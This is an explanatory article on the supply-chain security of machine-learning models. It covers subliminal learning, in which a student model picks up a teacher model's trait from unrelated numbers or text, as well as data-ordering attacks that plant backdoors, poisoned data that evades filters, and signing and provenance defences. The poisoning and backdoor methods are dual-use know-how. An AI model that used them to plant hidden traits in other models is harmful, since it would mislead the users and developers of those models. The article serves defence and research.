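A filter can detect gibberish, but some training data can change a model without containing anything suspicious. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that one language model can pick up a trait by training on another model's output, even if that output is unrelated to the trait. They called this subliminal learning.

*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes how researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves owls and have it generate something unrelated, such as sequences of numbers. They remove any output that refers to owls and fine-tune a student model on the rest. The student starts as a copy of the same model without the instruction. A control student trains on numbers from a model that received no instruction about owls.

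A student model trained on numbers generated by a teacher model sometimes acquires the teacher's preference, such as a fondness for owls. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), the original study found this reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models and also showed it in Qwen2.5-7B. The numbers would still match their SHA-256 digest, and a filter that searched them for references to owls would find nothing.

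In the original experiments, transfer through numbers largely required the teacher and student to share a base model. Cloud and colleagues' theory helps explain why. Consider a simplified version in which the teacher's weights differ from the base model's by a small amount Δ. For any given prompt, this changes the output by about JΔ, where J describes how the output responds to each weight. If the student starts from the base model and takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's, its weights move by

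ηJᵀJΔ

where η is the step size. The part of this movement that points towards the teacher is proportional to

Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η|JΔ|² ≥ 0

This can't be negative, so to this approximation, imitating the teacher on any prompt, even one about numbers, never moves the student away from the teacher. If the student started from a different base model, its output would depend on its weights differently from the teacher's, and the guarantee would no longer hold. The argument fits the owl experiment only loosely, because the teacher there differs from the student by an instruction, not by its weights.

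Later results on transfer between different base models are mixed. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of three animal preferences from an OLMo teacher to a Qwen student. The student named cats in 2.0% of its answers before training and 1.2% after. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) used far more data, a million number sequences from a Qwen model told to love cats. After training, a Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers. A Llama student named them in only a few percent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training. Each setting had only one run on the full dataset, though smaller repeated runs showed the same gap between the Qwen and Llama students.

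Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) provide the most systematic evidence in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They used Pythia and OLMo, two families of open research models, to vary what the teacher and student had in common. They counted a student as a success if it preferred the target animal more strongly than every control student did.

| Teacher and student | Successful students | Typical (median) increase among successes |
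|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same initial weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different initial weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

So a shared base model isn't necessary, but it makes the effect much stronger. The table covers small models, and in Pythia the strongest transfer between different models often came after long training that also made the student worse at ordinary language. Tang and colleagues also observed subliminal learning when they trained all of a model's weights, which suggests it doesn't depend on LoRA, a common method for training adapters.

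Their experiments suggest that number frequencies can carry part of the signal. They replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that kept the same frequencies, which removed any pattern in their order. In Pythia, this preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer between copies of the same model. A filter that examines each sequence separately would miss such a signal, but comparing number frequencies across the whole dataset might reveal it. In OLMo, only 5% to 36% of the transfer survived, so frequencies would be less useful for detection there.

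Ordinary text may carry traits between models more easily than numbers do. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that a preference could pass between model families through text, even after filters had removed all references to its subject. Choosing a different base model from the one that generated the data is therefore not a reliable defence. Unlike in the 250-document result, the strength of the effect depended on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than their number, so adding trusted data should weaken it. The researchers recommend examining the trained model as well as the data, although their audits detected only some of the attacks.

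### The same data in a different order

In the Pythia experiment, changing the order of the training data made transfer much weaker, even with the same initial weights. An attacker can exploit the effect of order without changing any examples.

Order matters because a model learns from a few examples at a time. Suppose a model has one weight that starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each example it sees. The weight ends at 0.75 if the examples are 0, 0, 1, 1, but at about 0.19 if they are 1, 1, 0, 0. Real training uses much smaller steps and usually repeats the data several times, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.

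*Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021) tested deliberately chosen data orders and found that some models lost less than 2 percentage points of accuracy, while others lost 80. Reordering can also plant a backdoor of a type that Clifford and colleagues classified.

A separate digest for each example can't reveal this, because every example is unchanged. The user needs an ordered manifest, a list of the examples' digests in the intended order, and a digest of the list itself:

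D = SHA-256(h₁‖h₂‖…‖h_N)

Swapping any two different examples changes D, as does removing, adding or repeating one. A check of individual examples could miss any of these changes. A digest of a single archive gives the same protection, as long as the software reads the examples in the order the archive stores them.

A manifest of hashes usually doesn't fix the order in which a model receives training examples, because training software shuffles the data first. An attacker who controls the shuffling can choose a harmful order after the user has verified the manifest. To catch this, the developer can have the training program record the actual order and compute a digest of it. If the shuffling is repeatable, a separate trusted computer can work out the expected order from the same seed (the number that starts the random number generator) and compare digests. The seed should come from someone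 the attacker can't influence, because otherwise the attacker could try many seeds and pick the one that does the most damage.

When a dataset is a list of web addresses, a user's manifest will rarely match the maintainer's, because some images will have disappeared or changed. The user can still check each image, discard those that fail and make a new manifest of the rest. Colleagues can later use that manifest to confirm that they are training on the same images in the same order.

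## What do signatures and provenance records add?

A signature ties a model's files to a person or organisation that vouches for them. A provenance record adds that party's account of how it made the files. Neither shows that a model is safe, because a dishonest publisher can sign a backdoored file or write a false record. They mainly help a user who already trusts a publisher and wants to check that a download came from that publisher.

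### One model from signing to download

Suppose the company that trained the spam filter publishes it as four files: the weights, the settings, the tokenizer and a wrapper script. A signature on the weights alone would leave the other three unprotected, as in the tests by Arif and colleagues. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a signing format that can cover all four. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* that the format treats a model's files as one unit, whatever their format or size, and can include datasets.

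The company's software computes a digest of each file and lists the names and digests in a manifest:

M = (name₁, h₁), (name₂, h₂), (name₃, h₃), (name₄, h₄)

The company then signs the manifest M with a private key, which produces the signature σ = Sign(private key, M). According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*, a separate file holds both the manifest and the signature, and the company can store this file next to the model.

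A user's software checks the signature σ with the company's public key, hashes the received files and compares the results with the manifest. If someone changes even one byte of the wrapper, its digest won't match the manifest, and if they also change the manifest, the signature check will fail. The software should also reject any file that isn't in the manifest.

The company can sign with a key it already has or use Sigstore, which ties signatures to logins. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (McCann, 2026) describes the Sigstore process. The company logs in through an identity provider, receives a short-lived certificate, and signs. Sigstore then records the signature in a public log. The company has no long-term key to steal, but anyone who can log in as the company can also sign as it.

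| Step | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash every file | The exact contents of each file | Whether the contents were already harmful |
| List the digests in a manifest | Which files belong together | Whether the publisher left out a file that the software reads |
| Sign the manifest | Someone with the key or login vouched for the list | Whether that person was honest, or a thief |
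| Record the signature in a public log (optional) | The signature is visible to everyone | Whether anyone is watching the log |
| Verify on download | The received files match the signed list | Whether the model changes later, for example through quantization |

### How a transparency log works

A transparency log is a public list designed so that its operator can add entries but can't change or remove old ones without others being able to notice. It arranges the digests of its entries in a tree. With four entries, the digest at the top is

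root = H(H(h₁‖h₂)‖H(h₃‖h₄))

where H is the hash function. To prove that the third entry is in the log, the operator supplies h₄ and H(h₁‖h₂). The user computes h₃, combines it with these two values and checks that the result equals the published root. Each doubling of the log adds one digest to the proof, so a log with a billion entries needs only about 30 digests, or 960 bytes with SHA-256.

Suppose a thief uses the company's login to sign a backdoored filter. If the signature goes into the log, the company can find it there. If it doesn't, users who require a log entry will reject the filter. But the company has to monitor the log, and some users may install the filter before the company notices the signature.

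The log also doesn't record where a user got a file. As McCann points out, an artifact uploaded to two registries has the same signature in both.

### Accepting the right signature

A valid signature gives little protection unless the downloader checks who signed the file. Suppose a developer, Northlight, publishes a spam filter on a hub and later abandons its account, but many scripts still download "northlight/spam-filter". If the hub lets someone else register the name, the new owner can upload a backdoored filter at the same address, and the scripts will fetch it the next time they run. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described this kind of attack in 2025 as model namespace reuse. The hub's digest will match the new file, and the new owner can add a valid signature in their own name.

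A script can prevent this by pinning the original file's digest: storing it and rejecting any file that doesn't match. It can also pin the signer and accept only files that Northlight has signed. Pinning the signer is more convenient because it allows updates, which a pinned digest would block, but it is secure only if nobody else can take over the signer's identity. If Northlight signed with an email address at a domain that has since expired, whoever buys the domain might be able to sign as Northlight.

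Users of ordinary software packages have faced a similar problem. McCann recounts that in 2021 the researcher Birsan demonstrated an attack on Apple, Microsoft, PayPal and more than 30 other organisations. The attacker publishes a package with the same name as a company's private one but a higher version number. If the company's software looks for packages in several registries, it may install the public package instead.

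McCann proposes that every registry sign what it distributes and that users pin the registry's key. This would stop a public registry's package from replacing a private one. It wouldn't stop namespace reuse by itself, because the new file comes from the right hub, which would sign it. Pinning the publisher's key, which McCann also proposes, would help with that.

Even with a pinned signer, an attacker can choose among all the files that signer has signed. In *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, Kliukovkin (2026) notes that someone who controls the storage could substitute an older version, perhaps one with a known flaw, or a different model from the same publisher. He recommends that users specify the model's name and, where possible, its version. He has not yet settled how his design should ensure that a version is recent.

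*Signing ML Artifacts* (Coalition for Secure AI, 2026) leaves users to decide whose claims to trust. A company that learns of a stolen key can then stop accepting signatures made with it, without waiting for the hub to act.

### If an intruder controls the hub

Someone who hijacks a publisher's account or controls a whole hub can replace a model and its digest together. In either case, users need a digest recorded elsewhere before the intrusion.

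An intruder can't forge the publisher's signature but can delete it. Kliukovkin therefore argues that the software should refuse to start a model if the signature is wrong or missing, or if the verification program crashes. This lets an intruder keep the model from starting, which Kliukovkin considers the right trade-off. His design also has a mode that only warns the operator, but he says it doesn't guarantee integrity and is only for a limited migration period.

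Users also need a trustworthy copy of the public key. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* tells users to download the certificate containing this key from NVIDIA's catalogue service. An intruder who controlled that whole service could replace the model, signature and certificate together, and verification would succeed. A user who had saved the certificate earlier would detect the change.

A transparency log can protect digests too. McCann describes one that records the expected checksum of every version of a Go module (a package of code in the programming language Go). The user's software compares each download with the log, so nobody can quietly replace a version already published. A model hub could record the checksums of its revisions in the same way, preferably in a log that someone else runs.

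### Tampered releases from official channels

Sometimes the harmful file comes from the real publisher's release channel. LiteLLM is a software library that lets applications call different language models through a common interface. Cesarano and Monperrus report that early in 2026 attackers used a compromised dependency in LiteLLM's automated build and release system to publish a backdoored version. That version stole cloud credentials, SSH keys (used to log in to other computers) and secrets from Kubernetes, a system for running software on groups of servers.

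Whether a signature could have protected users depends on how the attackers published the release. Cesarano and Monperrus describe the incident as a compromise of the build system. A compromised build system can add malicious code and still produce valid signatures. If the attackers had only stolen a password for uploading packages, a user who required a signature from the build system would have rejected the release.

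Pinning a digest helps in both cases, but only until the user updates. A company that had pinned the previous version would have kept running it. Waiting a few days before adopting a new release gives others time to discover a problem, but it also delays security fixes.

Attackers may also manipulate the person who holds the signing key. McCann says the 2024 backdoor in xz-utils, a set of compression tools, showed that signed packages remain vulnerable to this.

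### Records of how a model was made

Google (2025) identifies several points in the supply chain where someone could compromise a model and says that signing could prevent most of these compromises. A signature on the finished model protects only against later changes, so earlier steps need their own signed records.

For the spam filter, the company could make a record each time it cleans the emails, trains the model, converts the file format or quantizes the weights. Each record would include the digests of the step's inputs and outputs and a description of the procedure. The records form a chain if

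output digest of step i = input digest of step i + 1

If an attacker swaps the cleaned emails before training, the training record won't match the cleaning record. But if the attacker adds the "violet harbour" emails before cleaning, all the records will match, because the company did clean those emails and train on them.

The records also can't reveal an attack by someone who controls the training computers. In an example from Cesarano and Monperrus, an attacker takes over a legitimate training cluster and produces a backdoored model with valid records. Repeating the training elsewhere wouldn't expose the attack, because the digests would differ even if nobody had tampered with either run. They argue that in-toto and SLSA, two frameworks for recording how software is made, only shift the user's trust from the artifact to whoever signs the record.

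Their proposal to compare hashes at every repeatable step, which they call compositional verification, would work as follows for the spam filter.

| Step | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|
| Clean the emails | Repeat the step and compare digests |
| Train the model | Check a signed statement that the company followed a stated procedure under controlled conditions |
| Convert the file format | Repeat the step and compare digests |
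| Quantize the weights | Repeat the step with the same software and settings, and compare digests |

Only the training step would still require trusting someone's account. But an outsider needs the original emails to repeat the cleaning. A company can't publish private emails, so it might have to let an independent auditor repeat the cleaning instead. Cesarano and Monperrus acknowledge that licences, trade secrets and fear of liability also discourage disclosure.

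They suggest getting better evidence about training either by running it on hardware that can prove which program it ran, or by repeating the training and testing whether the results fall within the expected range. They say neither method yet exists at the scale of the largest training runs. The statistical test could also miss a backdoor that barely affects the measured behaviour, so the hardware approach seems more promising for this purpose.

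Provenance records can be useful even when they fail to prevent an attack. After the Stanford Internet Observatory found child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, it recommended withdrawing models trained on the dataset where feasible. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that nobody could automate this, because no software connected the dataset to the models. If every model came with a record of its training data's digest, a hub could search for the ones trained on LAION-5B. The search would miss models whose makers left it out of their records.

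### How long verification takes

Hashing a model need not slow down a download. Kliukovkin timed downloads of test files the size of real models, with and without SHA-256:

| Size of download | No hashing | Hashing during download | Hashing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 GB | 190.3 seconds | 190.4 seconds | 203.6 seconds |
| 140 GB | 2,220.4 seconds | 2,219.8 seconds | 3,406.8 seconds |

Hashing during the download added almost no time because the processor could hash the data faster than it arrived. Hashing the 140 GB afterwards took another 20 minutes because the computer had to read everything from disk again. The larger download ran at only about 63 megabytes per second, so hashing might cause a delay on a much faster connection. Kliukovkin didn't measure how long it takes to verify a signature, but that time shouldn't depend on the size of the model.

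Speed matters more if a company checks a model every time the model loads. *Sentry*, by Gan and Ghodsi, argues that a single check on download may not be enough, citing an intern at ByteDance who sabotaged the company's models. Their system hashes a model on the graphics processor (GPU) that will run it. It divides the weights into blocks, hashes many of them at once and combines the digests in a tree like the one in a transparency log.

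With SHA3, a newer hash function, they report that it was up to 269 times as fast as hashing on an ordinary processor. With SHA-256, it was 1.1 to 30 times as fast on their main test GPU and up to 52 times as fast on another GPU, the A100. The gain was smaller because ordinary processors have special instructions for SHA-256. The comparison also favors the GPU, because the baseline hashed each model in sequence on a machine with 64 processor cores. A hash tree that used all the cores would probably have narrowed the gap. The largest model tested had 1.6 billion parameters, which is small for a language model today.

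A tree digest differs from the ordinary SHA-256 digest of the same data, so a user can't compare it with the ordinary digest on a hub. The publisher has to sign a tree digest computed the same way as the user's.

For datasets, Gan and Ghodsi add up the digests of the individual records. The total doesn't depend on the order, so training software can shuffle the data and still verify it. On CIFAR-10, loading, verifying and preparing the data was up to 27 times as fast as on an ordinary processor. But the design has some weaknesses:

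- The total stays the same if an attacker reorders the data to harm the model.
- The software knows the total only after reading every record, so the model may already have trained on the whole dataset once before the check fails.
- In their example, an image's digest covers only its pixels, so a changed label might go undetected.
- An attacker who can alter many records can look for changes that cancel out in the total. The totals are 512 bits long. If the attacker can alter about 33,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, a known method (Wagner's generalized birthday attack) would take roughly 2^47 operations, or under three minutes at a trillion operations per second. A much longer total would make this impractical.

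Spoczynski and Melara (2025) claim in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* that hashing on GPUs can cut the time to check a 100-gigabyte model from minutes to seconds. This is plausible, but they also claim a delay of less than a millisecond per gigabyte. They give a transfer rate of 32 gigabytes per second from main memory to the GPU, so the transfer alone takes about 31 milliseconds per gigabyte. The claimed delay could apply only to data already on the GPU.

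They also want to close the gap between checking a model and running it. However, their sample code hashes the model file and then reads it from disk again to load it, so an attacker could swap the file in between. Their plan to make the verification tamper-proof depends on TDX Connect, a hardware security feature that Intel had not yet released.

### Who signs and who verifies

According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. However, its security documentation describes complete coverage of the catalogue as an "eventual goal". The two statements may refer to different models, since NGC may also host models that NVIDIA doesn't publish itself.

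NVIDIA signs a model just before publication, so the signature can't reveal tampering during training or packaging. On the signed versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, the signature shows that NVIDIA vouched for the files, not that Meta did.

There is less evidence of signing elsewhere. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the OpenSSF specification, says Google's Kaggle is adopting it. Cesarano and Monperrus cite earlier research by Jiang and others reporting that provenance information on Hugging Face is often incomplete and rarely signed.

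Verification appears to lag behind signing. NVIDIA's software for running models compares checksums automatically, but users have to verify signatures separately. They have to install two tools, identify the right version of the model, download the model, its signature and the certificate, and then run the check. Following the instructions verifies this separate download, not the copy that the software is running. Nguyen and colleagues' study of code on GitHub suggests that developers rarely check the models they load.

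In July 2026, Kliukovkin found that publishers had begun signing models but that enforcement "remains manual" when a server downloads one. He studied KServe, a widely used open-source platform for running models on Kubernetes. When a server starts, KServe typically downloads the model from a storage service or hub without comparing it with a trusted digest. Administrators can set rules that Kubernetes applies before the server starts, but they can examine only the model's address. The file at that address might change before the download, so KServe would need to check the data as it arrives.

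Administrators can already automate some checks. They can package a model as a container image, which Kubernetes can identify by its digest. They can also install a Sigstore add-on, included in one of Red Hat's products, that verifies model signatures before a server starts. The add-on protects only servers that an administrator has marked for checking, so it does nothing by default.

Kliukovkin has proposed building digest and signature checks into KServe, and the project's developers were still reviewing the proposal when he wrote. He therefore has an interest in showing that the checks are needed, but NVIDIA's instructions support his main finding that users still have to arrange signature checks themselves.
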